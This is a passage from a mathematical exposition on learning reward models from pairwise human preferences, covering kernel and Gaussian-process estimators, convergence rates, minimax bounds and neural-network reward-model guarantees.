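### One comparison by hand

Suppose that answers are points on a line, that a labeller prefers 0 to 1, and that λ = 1. With the Gaussian kernel, K has the single entry

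k(0, 0) − 2k(0, 1) + k(1, 1) = 2 − 2(0.607) = 0.787.

The fitted gap is 0.787α, so the weight must satisfy α = 1/(1 + exp(0.787α)). Trying values gives α ≈ 0.42. The fitted gap is then about 0.33, and the predicted probability that the next labeller also prefers 0 is σ(0.33), or 58%.

The fitted reward is 0.42 · [k(·, 0) − k(·, 1)], which is 0.16 at 0 and −0.16 at 1. It approaches zero far from both points. Its highest value, 0.23, is at −0.54, so a policy that maximized this estimate would pick an answer that nobody has compared with anything.

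The effect of a second comparison on the fit depends on its difference-kernel value with the first. For the pairs (0, 1) and (0.2, 1.2), that value is 0.747, close to the 0.787 that either pair has with itself.

| Data | Weight of each comparison | Fitted gap between 0 and 1 | Predicted preference for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 beats 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 0 beats 1, and 0.2 beats 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 64% |
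| 0 beats 1, and 1.2 beats 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 0 beats 1, and 10 beats 11 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 58% |

A kernel estimate can use labeled comparisons to predict preferences on prompts that have no labels. A nearby comparison counts almost as a repeat of the same question, and a distant one has no effect.

The penalty shrinks every fitted gap towards zero, but its effect fades as labels accumulate. For a 60/40 split, whose true gap is 0.41, the fitted gap is 0.27 after ten labels and 0.39 after 150.

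Pásztor et al. and Kayal et al. both print the penalty on the weights as (λ/2)Σαᵢ², although the squared norm is αᵀKα. Implementing the printed version would give a gap of 0.27 instead of 0.33 in the example with one comparison.

### Gaussian-process preference learning

The penalized fit produces a single function without measuring its uncertainty. The Bayesian counterpart starts from a Gaussian-process prior, under which the rewards of any finite set of answers are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance k(a, b). Benavoli and Azzimonti trace the use of this prior for preferences to Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 work.

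The labels enter through a likelihood, which can be logistic or probit. The logistic likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model. The probit likelihood replaces σ with Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and corresponds to Gaussian noise in each judgement. When scaled to agree near a tie, the two curves differ mainly for pairs where one answer is much better. At a gap of 5, the worse answer wins 0.7% of the time under the logistic model and about 0.09% under the probit model, so a single mistaken label can distort a probit fit more.

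With the logistic likelihood and prior covariance k/λ, the penalized fit is exactly the most probable reward given the data. The match is closer for numerical scores with Gaussian noise. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018) explains that the whole posterior distribution is then Gaussian, and its mean equals the kernel ridge regression estimate, which is the penalized least-squares fit to the scores.

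Preference labels make the posterior skewed rather than Gaussian. Each label multiplies the prior by a sigmoid curve, which leaves large gaps in the labelled direction almost untouched and suppresses large gaps in the other direction. With a probit likelihood, the posterior is a skew Gaussian process, from which Benavoli and Azzimonti can sample efficiently. With a logistic likelihood, the posterior has no closed form, so researchers usually use random sampling or a Gaussian approximation, such as Laplace's method, which matches the height and curvature of the posterior at its peak.

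In the example with one comparison, the reward gap between 0 and 1 has a prior standard deviation of 0.89. After the label, the gap has a posterior mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The probability that 0 is better than 1 is then 66%, but the probability that the next labeller prefers 0 is only 57%. The penalized fit predicts 58% for the next label, which is close to the 57%, but it does not show the 34% chance that the ranking is wrong.

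Benavoli and Azzimonti show how this uncertainty shrinks with data. They simulated a person choosing without error between room temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the posterior was still inconclusive about whether the person preferred 20 or 18. After 40, the posterior probability that the person preferred 20 was near 1, even though no comparison had paired the two. This certainty depends on the kernel, which determines how quickly the reward may vary with temperature, and on the noise model.

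In another of their simulations, each temperature had its own random error, which was the same in every comparison involving that temperature. A model that assumed the 80 labels were independent fitted these errors as if they were real preferences and gave uncertainty estimates that were too low. The same risk arises whenever a dataset uses one response in many comparisons and some accidental feature of that response influences every labeller.

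Posterior uncertainty about the reward differs from disagreement among people. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a language-model reward that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. To compare two responses, it divides the difference in their means by their combined standard deviation. Each response's standard deviation describes how much judgements of that response vary, so it need not shrink as labels accumulate, whereas posterior uncertainty about the mean does.

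The main practical use of posterior uncertainty is deciding which labels to collect. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) places a Gaussian process over language models, with a kernel that compares their capabilities, to find a user's favorite model with few comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses uncertainty about rewards to choose which pairs of responses to label. Turning these uncertainty estimates into guaranteed bounds takes further work when earlier answers influence later questions.

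Drawing a reward from the Bayesian prior also differs from assuming that it lies in the kernel space. A draw from the prior has coefficients cₘ = √μₘ · ξₘ, where the ξₘ are independent standard normal variables. Its squared norm is Σ ξₘ², which is infinite if the kernel has infinitely many eigenvalues. In that case a typical draw lies outside the kernel space, as *Constructing Gaussian Processes via Samplets* notes, even though the prediction lies inside it. Theorems that assume a reward of bounded norm therefore do not cover a reward drawn from the prior.

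### What the data cannot determine

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot identify a part g(x) of the reward that depends only on the prompt. When the reward lies in a kernel space, as in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023), the penalty on its norm determines this part. If g is in the space, its inner product with k(·, aᵢ) − k(·, bᵢ) is zero for every comparison. The fitted reward is a weighted sum of these differences, so it is orthogonal to every prompt-only function in the space. Adding such a function would increase the norm without improving the fit. The penalty therefore fixes the level of the reward on each prompt without a separate convention.

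The difference kernel shows the same thing algebraically. If k includes a term k₀(x, x′) that depends only on prompts, that term is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels. *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) describes how to add constant functions to a kernel space by adding a constant to the kernel. The added constant has no effect with pairwise data, but it lets the model fit the average score when the data are numerical scores.

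With a Gaussian process, the variance shows the remaining uncertainty about each prompt's reward level. Suppose k₀ equals 1 for identical prompts and nearly 0 for unrelated ones. Then the variance of the reward gap between answers to two unrelated prompts stays at about 2 or more, no matter how many within-prompt labels are collected.

Comparisons also can't determine any component of the reward function that is equal for both responses in every pair collected so far. New pairs can reveal such a component, unlike one that depends only on the prompt. Until they do, the penalty sets it to zero.

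### Computing cost

The matrix K has n² entries, and standard methods for solving linear systems with it take time proportional to n³. At eight bytes per entry, it takes up 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 comparisons and 8 terabytes for a million. Scoring one new answer takes 2n kernel evaluations, which is slow if a policy needs millions of scores during training.

To reduce computation, one common approximation summarizes the function by its values at a limited number of "inducing" points. Benavoli and Azzimonti report that the computation time then grows only in proportion to n. However, the estimate depends on which points are chosen and how many, and theorems about the exact estimator don't automatically apply to it.

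### Kernels for text

To use a kernel on language, researchers first convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a pretrained model. Kayal and colleagues represented 275 restaurants by 32-number embeddings of their reviews, applied a Gaussian kernel, and treated users' star ratings as the rewards to learn from comparisons.

The kernel must also compare prompts. One simple choice is the product of a prompt kernel and a response kernel, k₁(x, x′) · k₂(y, y′). The difference kernel between a comparison on prompt x and one on prompt x′ is then k₁(x, x′) times the difference kernel of the responses, so a label on one prompt affects the reward estimates for another in proportion to how similar the prompts are.

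*Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) compares three kernels on embeddings, though for numerical relevance scores rather than preferences. The linear kernel uses the inner product of two embeddings, and the cosine kernel uses the inner product after scaling both to length 1. Both produce scores that favour a single direction in the embedding space. The Gaussian kernel can give high scores to several separate groups of texts, as when people like both a terse answer and a detailed one but not one in between. It needs a length scale, the distance over which similarity fades. Benavoli and Azzimonti choose the length scale by maximizing the probability of the observed labels under the model.

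No length scale helps if the embedding places texts with very different rewards close together. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested four standard embedding models on 11 datasets in which people wrote their own opinions and judged other statements. They checked whether the statement a person rated higher was closer, by cosine similarity, to the person's own text. The models got 58% to 65% of these cases right, against 50% for guessing.

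They then built 875 harder cases, each with one statement that kept a person's wording but reversed the opinion, and another that kept the opinion but changed the wording. Accuracy fell to between 6% and 48%. In one example, a statement that something "should be legal" had a similarity of 0.87 to its opposite and 0.82 to a paraphrase. Under a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1, a reward of norm 1 can differ by at most 0.49 between the opposites, but by up to 0.57 between the statement and its paraphrase. The kernel can still represent a strong preference between the opposites, but the reward then needs a larger norm, and it takes more labels to overcome the penalty on that norm.

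Blair and colleagues measured similarity, not the accuracy of a fitted kernel reward, so their study doesn't show how many extra labels a poor embedding requires. When votes on a topic are available, a possible remedy is to project the embedding onto a few dimensions learned from those votes. This predicted preferences better than retraining the whole embedding model, and in the example it changed the similarity of the opposite statement to −0.74 and that of the paraphrase to 0.99. But a kernel learned this way depends on the labels, and the standard convergence theorems assume a kernel fixed in advance.

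## How fast the kernel estimate converges

For a reward that is linear in d features, the average squared error falls as d/n. Most kernels correspond to infinitely many features, so this bound would be infinite. The norm penalty keeps the error finite by suppressing the directions in the kernel space that the data can't resolve. The effective dimension, which counts the remaining directions, replaces d in the bound.

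The rate is easiest to derive for numerical scores, where each label is the true reward gap D of a pair plus independent noise of variance τ². The estimate is the reward r that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (D̂ᵢ − sᵢ)² + λ‖r‖²,

where sᵢ is the score for pair i and D̂ᵢ is the gap that r gives it. The loss is now an average instead of a sum, so λ has the effect that nλ had in the earlier formula for kernel logistic regression.

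### Bias and variance

Let μⱼ and eⱼ be the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the difference kernel, for pairs drawn in the same way as the data. Write the true gap as D = Σ cⱼeⱼ, so that ‖r‖² = Σ cⱼ²/μⱼ. Suppose for the moment that the eigenfunctions are exactly orthogonal on the sampled pairs, as they are on average. The scores then give a separate estimate of each coefficient cⱼ with variance τ²/n, and the penalty multiplies that estimate by

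μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ).

A direction whose eigenvalue is far above λ passes through almost unchanged, and one whose eigenvalue is far below λ shrinks to nearly nothing.

The shrinkage causes bias. On average, the estimate of cⱼ is too small by a fraction λ/(μⱼ + λ), so the squared bias is

Σ λ²cⱼ²/(μⱼ + λ)² = λ Σ (cⱼ²/μⱼ) · λμⱼ/(μⱼ + λ)² ≤ (λ/4)‖r‖².

The last step holds because λμ/(μ + λ)² is at most 1/4. So the squared bias is at most of order λ for any reward in the kernel space.

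The shrinkage also reduces the variance. Adding up what remains in each direction gives

(τ²/n) Σ [μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ)]² ≤ τ²N(λ)/n, where N(λ) = Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ).

N(λ) is the effective dimension. If only d eigenvalues are nonzero, N(λ) is at most d and the bound goes back to d/n.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the reward has norm 1, and there are 10,000 scores with noise variance τ² = 4. At that noise level, one score is about as informative as one comparison between equally good answers.

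| λ | Effective dimension | Squared bias, at most | Variance, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 15.2 | 0.0025 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 49.2 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 | 157 | 0.00003 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The best λ is close to 0.01. The reward has infinitely many unknown coefficients, but at that λ the variance matches that of a linear model with about 15 features.

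### Eigenvalue decay sets the rate

If the eigenvalues fall as j^(−b) with b > 1, the effective dimension N(λ) grows as λ^(−1/b). About λ^(−1/b) eigenvalues are above λ, and each adds between ½ and 1 to N(λ). Because b > 1, the smaller eigenvalues together add an amount of the same order. This condition on b is mild, since the eigenvalues of a bounded kernel have a finite sum.

The total error is smallest when bias and variance are about equal:

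λ = λ^(−1/b)/n, which gives λ = n^(−b/(b+1)).

The squared error then also falls as n^(−b/(b+1)). Halving it takes 2^((b+1)/b) times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times for b = 2 and 2.4 times for b = 4. This factor approaches 4 as b falls to 1 and 2 as b grows. In the earlier formula, where the loss is a sum, the penalty should grow as n^(1/(b+1)).

The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of j, so the exponent in its convergence rate is close to 1. In many dimensions, however, this fast rate begins only after a very large number of comparisons. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions, the kernel's eigenfunctions come in groups of equal eigenvalue, one for each polynomial degree, and 53,130 of them have degree 5 or less. Resolving all of these to a root-mean-square error of 0.1 would take about 21 million comparisons between close answers, and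 the fast rate sets in only after at least that many.

*Kernel regression, minimax rates and effective dimensionality* (2016) points out that there is no strong reason to expect the eigenvalues to follow a power law when the data are complex. It extends the theory to other patterns, including eigenvalues that stay level for a while and then drop. The bound in terms of N(λ) does not need a power law. A developer can estimate N(λ) before collecting any labels, because it depends on the pairs and not on anyone's answers. The estimate replaces μⱼ with the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K divided by n.

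### Extra smoothness

Membership in the kernel space requires Σ cⱼ²/μⱼ to be finite. The source condition asks for more, namely that

Σ cⱼ²/μⱼ^c is finite for some c between 1 and 2.

At c = 1, the condition only requires the reward to belong to the kernel's function space. A larger c requires the reward to put less weight on the rough eigenfunctions. In a Sobolev space, whose norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order m, the reward must have about c·m derivatives instead of m.

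Repeating the bias calculation gives a squared bias of order λ^c. The variance doesn't change. The best λ is now n^(−b/(bc+1)), and the squared error falls as

n^(−bc/(bc+1)).

With b = 2, raising c from 1 to 2 improves the exponent from 2/3 to 4/5. Raising c above 2 doesn't improve the penalized estimate's exponent any further. The penalty shrinks even the strongest direction, with eigenvalue μ₁, by a fraction of about λ/μ₁, so the squared bias can't fall faster than λ². *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reviews a result showing that kernel gradient flow, which controls roughness by stopping the fit early, achieves the matching rate for higher c as well.

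### The minimax result for least squares

The calculation so far treats the eigenfunctions as exactly orthogonal on the sample. Caponnetto and De Vito (2007), in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, removed that simplification. They considered all distributions whose eigenvalues lie between two constant multiples of j^(−b), whose target satisfies the source condition with a bounded sum, and whose noise has light tails. Penalized least squares attains the rate n^(−bc/(bc+1)) over this whole class when c is above 1. At c = 1 the rate is (log n/n)^(b/(b+1)), which is slower by a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no estimator has a better exponent over the class.

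Caponnetto and de Vito's (2007) proof contained a mistake in the constant for the effective dimension. Sutherland (2017) corrected it in *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)* and showed that the main theorem still holds.

The rate is more useful than the constants. In the example above, with λ = 0.01, the proof requires about 3.7 million labels for the theorem to apply with 95% probability, whereas the simplified calculation makes the same λ a good choice for 10,000 labels.

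The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Giving each of the first J coefficients a size of √(ε/J), with either sign, produces 2^J candidate functions. Many of them differ from one another by a squared error of about ε, and all satisfy the source condition if J is at most about ε^(−1/(bc)). Identifying the right candidate takes about J units of information, and each label provides at most about ε, so no estimator can reliably do better than an error of about ε with fewer than J/ε labels. Taking the largest allowed J and setting n = J/ε gives ε = n^(−bc/(bc+1)), the same rate as the upper bound.

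Later work has mostly relaxed the conditions for this result. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) proves the same rates for noise with much heavier tails. This matters for scores but not for comparisons, because comparison labels take only two values. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) still uses the 2007 lower bound as its benchmark and shows that, for easier targets, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent reaches it. This avoids solving a linear system with n unknowns.

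### From scores to comparisons

Binary labels make little difference to the lower bound. In the proof by Caponnetto and De Vito, each label already takes one of two values, L or −L, and the probability of L is ½(1 + D/L). This is the linear choice model that some theorists use instead of the Bradley-Terry model. The counting argument still works with the logistic function, because the KL divergence between Bradley-Terry labels with gaps D and D′ is at most (D − D′)²/8, so a comparison gives no more information about small differences than the argument allows.

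The upper bound is harder to transfer because the bias-variance calculation relies on the squared loss having the same curvature everywhere. The logistic loss has curvature σ′(t), which shrinks as the gap grows, so it is approximately a squared loss only near the true reward. One crude remedy is to use the smallest curvature anywhere in the allowed range, as in the linear bound of Zhu and colleagues, but this introduces a very large curvature factor.

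Self-concordance is a better remedy. The slope of the logistic loss's curvature is never larger than the curvature itself:

|σ″(t)| ≤ σ′(t).

Moving from a gap of t to t + u therefore changes the curvature by a factor of at most e^|u|. This bound depends on how far the estimate is from the truth, not on how large the rewards are, so if every fitted gap is within 0.5 of the truth, the curvature is right to within a factor of 1.65 whether the true gap is 0 or 5. Francis Bach brought the idea to this problem in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009), which covers kernel methods but treats the inputs as fixed and the model as correct.

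Marteau-Ferey, Ostrovskii and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Least-Squares*, extended the argument to random inputs and obtained the fast rates. Their proof has three steps.

1. With unlimited data, the penalized fit would differ from the true reward only by bias. They show that this fit lies in a region around the true reward where the curvature is nearly constant.
2. The curvature measured on the sample is within a factor of two of the true curvature once n is large enough.
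3. The random part of the gradient, measured relative to the curvature, has squared size of about N(λ)/n.

The excess loss, meaning the expected logistic loss of the estimate minus that of the true reward, is then at most a constant times the sum of the squared bias and N(λ)/n. N(λ) is the effective dimension after weighting each pair by the curvature of its loss, σ′(D). The bound has no separate noise level because the variance of a Bradley-Terry label is also σ′(D), which cancels the curvature. The curvature factor reappears only when one converts excess loss into squared error of the reward gaps.

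For 1 < c ≤ 2, the exponent is bc/(bc + 1), the same as for least squares. Once there are enough labels, the constants in the general bound are at most 414, however large the reward's norm. The extra smoothness helps because the bias and the region of nearly constant curvature both shrink as λ falls, but the bias shrinks faster and ends up inside the region.

A reward that is in the space but no smoother (c = 1) lacks this protection. The general bound still gives n^(−b/(b+1)) for a suitable λ, but with constants of up to 256e^(6R‖r‖), where R is the largest norm of k(·, a) − k(·, b). With a Gaussian kernel and a reward of norm 1, this upper limit is more than a million. Marteau-Ferey and colleagues also give a version whose constants grow only polynomially with the norm, but its rate is slower, at n^(−1/2). Exponential constants aren't always an artefact of the proof. Marteau-Ferey and colleagues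 cite a lower bound by Hazan and others, who built a case in which the assumed model is wrong and the error of logistic regression does have such constants until n is exponentially large.

### Applying the theorem to preferences

*Beyond Least-Squares* covers many losses, and its logistic example attaches each binary label to a single input, not to a pair. A comparison nevertheless fits that example exactly, with k(·, a) − k(·, b) as the feature vector of the pair, so the theorem covers the pairwise logistic loss without a new proof. It requires three things:

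- The comparisons are independent draws from one distribution.
- The kernel space contains a reward that minimizes the expected loss.
- The eigenvalues of the difference kernel fall fast enough.

The eigenvalue requirement is usually met. If two answers to a prompt are drawn independently, the average squared difference between any function's values on them is twice that function's variance within the prompt. The eigenvalues of the difference kernel are therefore at most twice those of the original kernel, so they fall at least as fast.

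Independence is a bigger problem, since datasets often contain several answers per prompt and all the pairs among them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation for numerical scores, using an estimator that fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. If the candidate rewards form a finite list, one term in the error bound shrinks as the number of prompts grows and the other as the total number of scores grows, so adding answers per prompt reduces only the second term. For linear rewards, the main term shrinks as the total number of scores grows, if there are enough prompts. The analysis does not cover kernel spaces or human choices.

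No paper appears to state matching upper and lower bounds for the pairwise logistic loss in a kernel space. One reason may be that theorists of preference learning have concentrated on simpler models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, observe that one typically gives the reward a parametric structure, such as a linear one. But existing results supply both halves:

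| Result | Numerical scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, c above 1 | Caponnetto and De Vito | Marteau-Ferey and colleagues, with pairs as inputs |
| Upper bound, c = 1 | Caponnetto and De Vito, with a logarithmic factor | Same exponent, but constants may be exponential in the norm |
| Lower bound | Caponnetto and De Vito | Same counting argument, with Bradley-Terry labels |
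| Several answers per prompt | Lee and colleagues, for finite and linear classes | No kernel result |

The lower bound carries over because every function in the difference kernel's space is the gap function of some reward, so the candidates in the counting argument correspond to rewards that people could have. *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms* (2017) independently supports this by proving a minimax lower bound over the unit ball of a kernel space for a family of models that includes logistic regression with binary labels. Its inputs are again single items, so one has to substitute pairs.

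The closest published match comes from survival analysis. In the proportional-hazards model, each patient's risk of dying at any moment is a common baseline multiplied by e^f, where f depends on the patient's characteristics. The probability that a particular patient is the next to die then has the same form as a Plackett-Luce choice, with f as the reward. As with rewards, adding a constant to f doesn't change these probabilities. *Upgrading survival models with CARE* (2025) estimates f in a kernel space and proves a lower bound that matches the leading bias and variance terms of its upper bound. Its patients form one long ranking, whereas preference datasets consist of many short ones.

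### Why some bounds are slower

Many papers on preference learning obtain a squared error of order n^(−1/2) because they use a general proof method that isn't specific to preferences. The method relies on the global Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can follow labels chosen by coin flips. For rewards of norm at most B under a Gaussian kernel, this complexity is at most B√(2/n). Standard theorems turn this into a bound of order B/√n on the excess loss. Pukdee and colleagues use this type of argument for Bradley-Terry rewards to show how the error depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and on which answers labellers compare.

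The bound is slow because it allows for the worst random fluctuation anywhere in the class, including at rewards far from the truth that the estimator would never choose. Near the truth, two rewards have similar losses on every comparison, so the random error in the difference between their losses is also small. If the squared error is ε, the fluctuation is about √(εN/n), where N is the effective dimension. The estimator can be fooled only while ε is smaller than this fluctuation, so

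ε ≤ √(εN/n), which gives ε ≤ N/n.

This is localization, and it accounts for the whole difference between the slow and fast rates. With b = 2, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons divides the fast bound by about 21 and the slow bound by 10. The slow bound is still useful because it needs no assumption about eigenvalues and gives nearly the right rate when b is close to 1.

Some bounds for human choices fall between the two. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Yang and Wang (2023) study people who choose among several actions at each of H steps, and assume that the values of those actions lie in a kernel space. The squared error in their proof is proportional to (log M)/n, where M is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within 1/n. If the eigenvalues fall as j^(−b), log M is at least of order n^(2/b). At b = 4 the bound is no better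 than n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−4/5) for the localized analysis, and at b = 2 or below it does not shrink as n grows. For a Gaussian kernel, log M grows only as a power of log n, so the bound is nearly as good as the localized one. The bound also contains a factor e^(2H), which makes it weak when people make many decisions in a row.

### Smoothness and dimension

The exponent b is easier to interpret for Sobolev spaces. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to ω grows as ω^d, so the j-th wave has a frequency of about j^(1/d). A norm that counts m derivatives gives that wave an eigenvalue of about j^(−2m/d). Hence b = 2m/d, and for a reward in the space the squared error falls as

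n^(−2m/(2m+d)).

This is a special case of the classical minimax rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for functions with s derivatives in d dimensions. The effect of dimension is easy to see with d = 20:

| Reward in 20 dimensions | Squared error falls as | Labels to halve it | Labels to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 derivatives (b = 4) | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| 20 derivatives (b = 2) | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times | 32 times |
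| Just over 10 derivatives (b near 1) | about n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 2 derivatives | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1 million times |

The first three rewards belong to a Sobolev kernel space, but the last does not. A Sobolev space is a kernel space only if m > d/2, which is the same condition as b > 1. When m ≤ d/2, the space contains functions that have no value at some points. In 20 dimensions, a function that grows as |x|^(−7) near zero has two derivatives in the Sobolev sense but is infinite at zero. The reproducing property, which gives the reward at a point as an inner product, can't hold for such a function.

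Kernel theorems therefore do not remove the curse of dimensionality. They guarantee that halving the error takes at most four times the data in any dimension, but only for rewards that get smoother as the dimension grows. With a 768-dimensional embedding, a reward in a Sobolev kernel space must have more than 384 derivatives. Whether human preferences are that smooth in any given embedding is an empirical question.

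A kernel estimate can still learn rougher rewards, but more slowly. A reward with s derivatives satisfies the source condition for a Sobolev kernel of order m with c = s/m, which is below 1 when s is below m. *Towards Optimal Sobolev Norm Rates for the Vector-Valued Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2023) proves rates for such targets under least squares. With b = 2m/d, the formula n^(−bc/(bc+1)) becomes n^(−2s/(2s+d)), so using a kernel that is too smooth for the reward does not worsen the exponent with a well-chosen λ. For the logistic loss, Marteau-Ferey and colleagues exclude the case c < 1, where they expect a similar result but do not prove it.

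The nearest result for preferences uses a different estimator and additional labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* analyses fitting splines or similar functions to comparisons, together with labels that record whether each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. The estimate of the average reward has a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes and s is the smoothness of the reward or of its noise level, whichever is lower. The threshold labels reveal the absolute level of the reward, so the result does not cover learning from comparisons alone. It also assumes Gaussian noise in people's judgements and gives only an upper bound.

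These rates depend heavily on the assumption that a single reward function explains people's choices. Lei and Shi (2023) drop this assumption in *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels*. They use the kernel that allows cyclic preferences and treat each pair as one input, which doubles the dimension. Up to logarithmic factors, their squared error for a preference function with s derivatives falls as n^(−s/(s+d)). With s = 2 and d = 20, halving the squared error takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with 64 times when the comparisons come from a reward with two derivatives. The doubling can also occur with neural networks, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) avoids it by scoring each response separately.

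Lei and Shi also show that if the items lie on a surface of lower dimension than the embedding, the d in their rate is the dimension of the surface. Their data are n items with known labels and all the pairs among them, so the theorem does not directly cover independent human comparisons. In their setting, at s = 2, halving the error takes about 2,000 times the data when d is 20. If the items lie on a five-dimensional surface, it takes about 11 times the data, whether the embedding has 20 dimensions or 768.

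## Rates for neural-network reward models, and measured learning curves

A kernel estimate uses a fixed measure of similarity between answers, while a deep network changes its measure as it fits the labels. This makes the network more flexible but harder to analyse. Its loss is not convex in its weights, and in the theorems its size, instead of a norm penalty, limits its flexibility.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how large the network should be and how much regret remains. In their setting, each prompt comes with the same short list of possible responses, and labellers compare two at a time. The reward of each response is a function on a d-dimensional cube with Hölder smoothness β, meaning roughly that it has β bounded derivatives. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) They fit the network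 to n comparisons by maximum likelihood, and the policy then picks the response with the highest fitted reward.

### Approximation error and stochastic error

The fitted network has a lower expected likelihood than the true reward for two reasons. Even the best network of a given size can't match the true reward exactly, and this gap is the approximation error. The network that best fits the n labels is also usually not the best one of its size, and this gap is the stochastic error. A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the stochastic error.

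Luo and colleagues fix the width of the network and let its depth D grow with n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the approximation error is D^(−2β/d), and their bound on the stochastic error is D/√n. The two are equal at D = n^(d/(2d+4β)), and the squared error of the rewards then falls as

n^(−β/(d+2β)).

Going from likelihood to rewards requires a well-connected comparison graph on the responses. With K responses, the bound on the total squared error is proportional to √K/λ₂, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian that measures connectivity. Since λ₂ is at most 2/(K − 1), the bound grows at least as fast as K^(3/2), so it suits a small set of actions better than a chatbot's unlimited possible responses.

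The prescribed networks are also very different from those used in practice. For β = 2, d = 2 and a million comparisons, the formulas give a width of 8,208 units and a depth of 13,230 layers, or about 900 billion weights for a function of two variables. In simulations with ten-dimensional inputs, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons, much smaller networks did well. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, and a wide range of sizes had regret close to the lowest. All these runs used the same number of comparisons, so they don't test the exponent.

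### The margin condition

An error in the reward causes regret only if it changes which response comes out on top, and this happens most easily when the best two are nearly tied. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that near-ties are rare. For any rival response, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with probability at most ½ + t must be no more than

c · t^(α/(1−α)), with α between 0 and 1.

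Halving t halves the share of prompts at α = ½, as expected if the reward gaps are spread smoothly from zero upwards, and cuts it to a sixteenth at α = 0.8. The condition restricts nothing in the limit as α approaches 0 and rules out near-ties as α approaches 1.

Let ε be the squared error, summed over the responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order ε^(1/(3−2α)). With their rate for ε, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret falls as

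n^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))).

For β = 2 and d = 2, this is n^(−1/9) when α is near 0 and n^(−1/3) when α is near 1. Halving the regret bound takes 512 times as many labels in the first case and 8 times as many in the second.

The figure of 512 is too pessimistic, and a short argument improves it for any estimator. Pick a threshold t and split the prompts by how far off the learned reward is. Where the error is small compared with t, the policy loses at most t, and only on prompts whose margin is below t. These prompts contribute regret of order t^(1/(1−α)). The error is large on a share of prompts of order ε/t² at most. If each of those prompts costs the largest possible loss, the best choice of t gives the exponent 1/(3−2α). But the loss on a prompt is never more than √2 times the error on that prompt, so the second group contributes only about ε/t. The best t then gives

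regret of order ε^(1/(2−α)).

Without a margin condition, the regret is at most √(2ε). In the example, this bound scales as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many labels.

### The gap to the minimax rate

The classical minimax rate for the squared error is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Luo and colleagues prove a rate with half that exponent, which leaves a gap between n^(−1/3) and n^(−2/3) in the example.

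The proof loses a square root in two places. First, it bounds the likelihood lost through approximation by a multiple of the approximation error in the reward. But the true reward maximizes the expected likelihood, so a small error in the reward lowers it only by an amount on the order of the error squared. Second, the proof bounds the stochastic error by the worst fluctuation over all networks of the given size, a global argument that localization improves on. Fixing both steps replaces the two error bounds with D^(−4β/d) and D²/n. These balance at the same depth as before, and the squared error then falls at the minimax rate.

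| β = 2, d = 2 | Squared error | Regret, α near 0 | Regret, α near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/9) | n^(−1/3) |
| Same squared error, sharper step to regret | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/3) |
| Minimax squared error, sharper step to regret | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) |

That repair is only a sketch, but an earlier theorem supports it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, from 2024, bounds the KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities on the compared pairs, after capping very large log-ratios. Up to logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, the bound falls as

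n^(−(1+a)β/((1+a)β+d)).

Here a, between 0 and 1, measures how rare lopsided comparisons are. The share of pairs on which one response wins with probability t or less must be at most a constant times t^a. This condition restricts near-certain comparisons, whereas the margin condition of Luo and colleagues restricts close ones. Because the theorem already assumes bounded rewards, no win probability comes close to zero, so the condition holds at a = 1 with a larger constant. The exponent is then the minimax one, 2/3 in the example.

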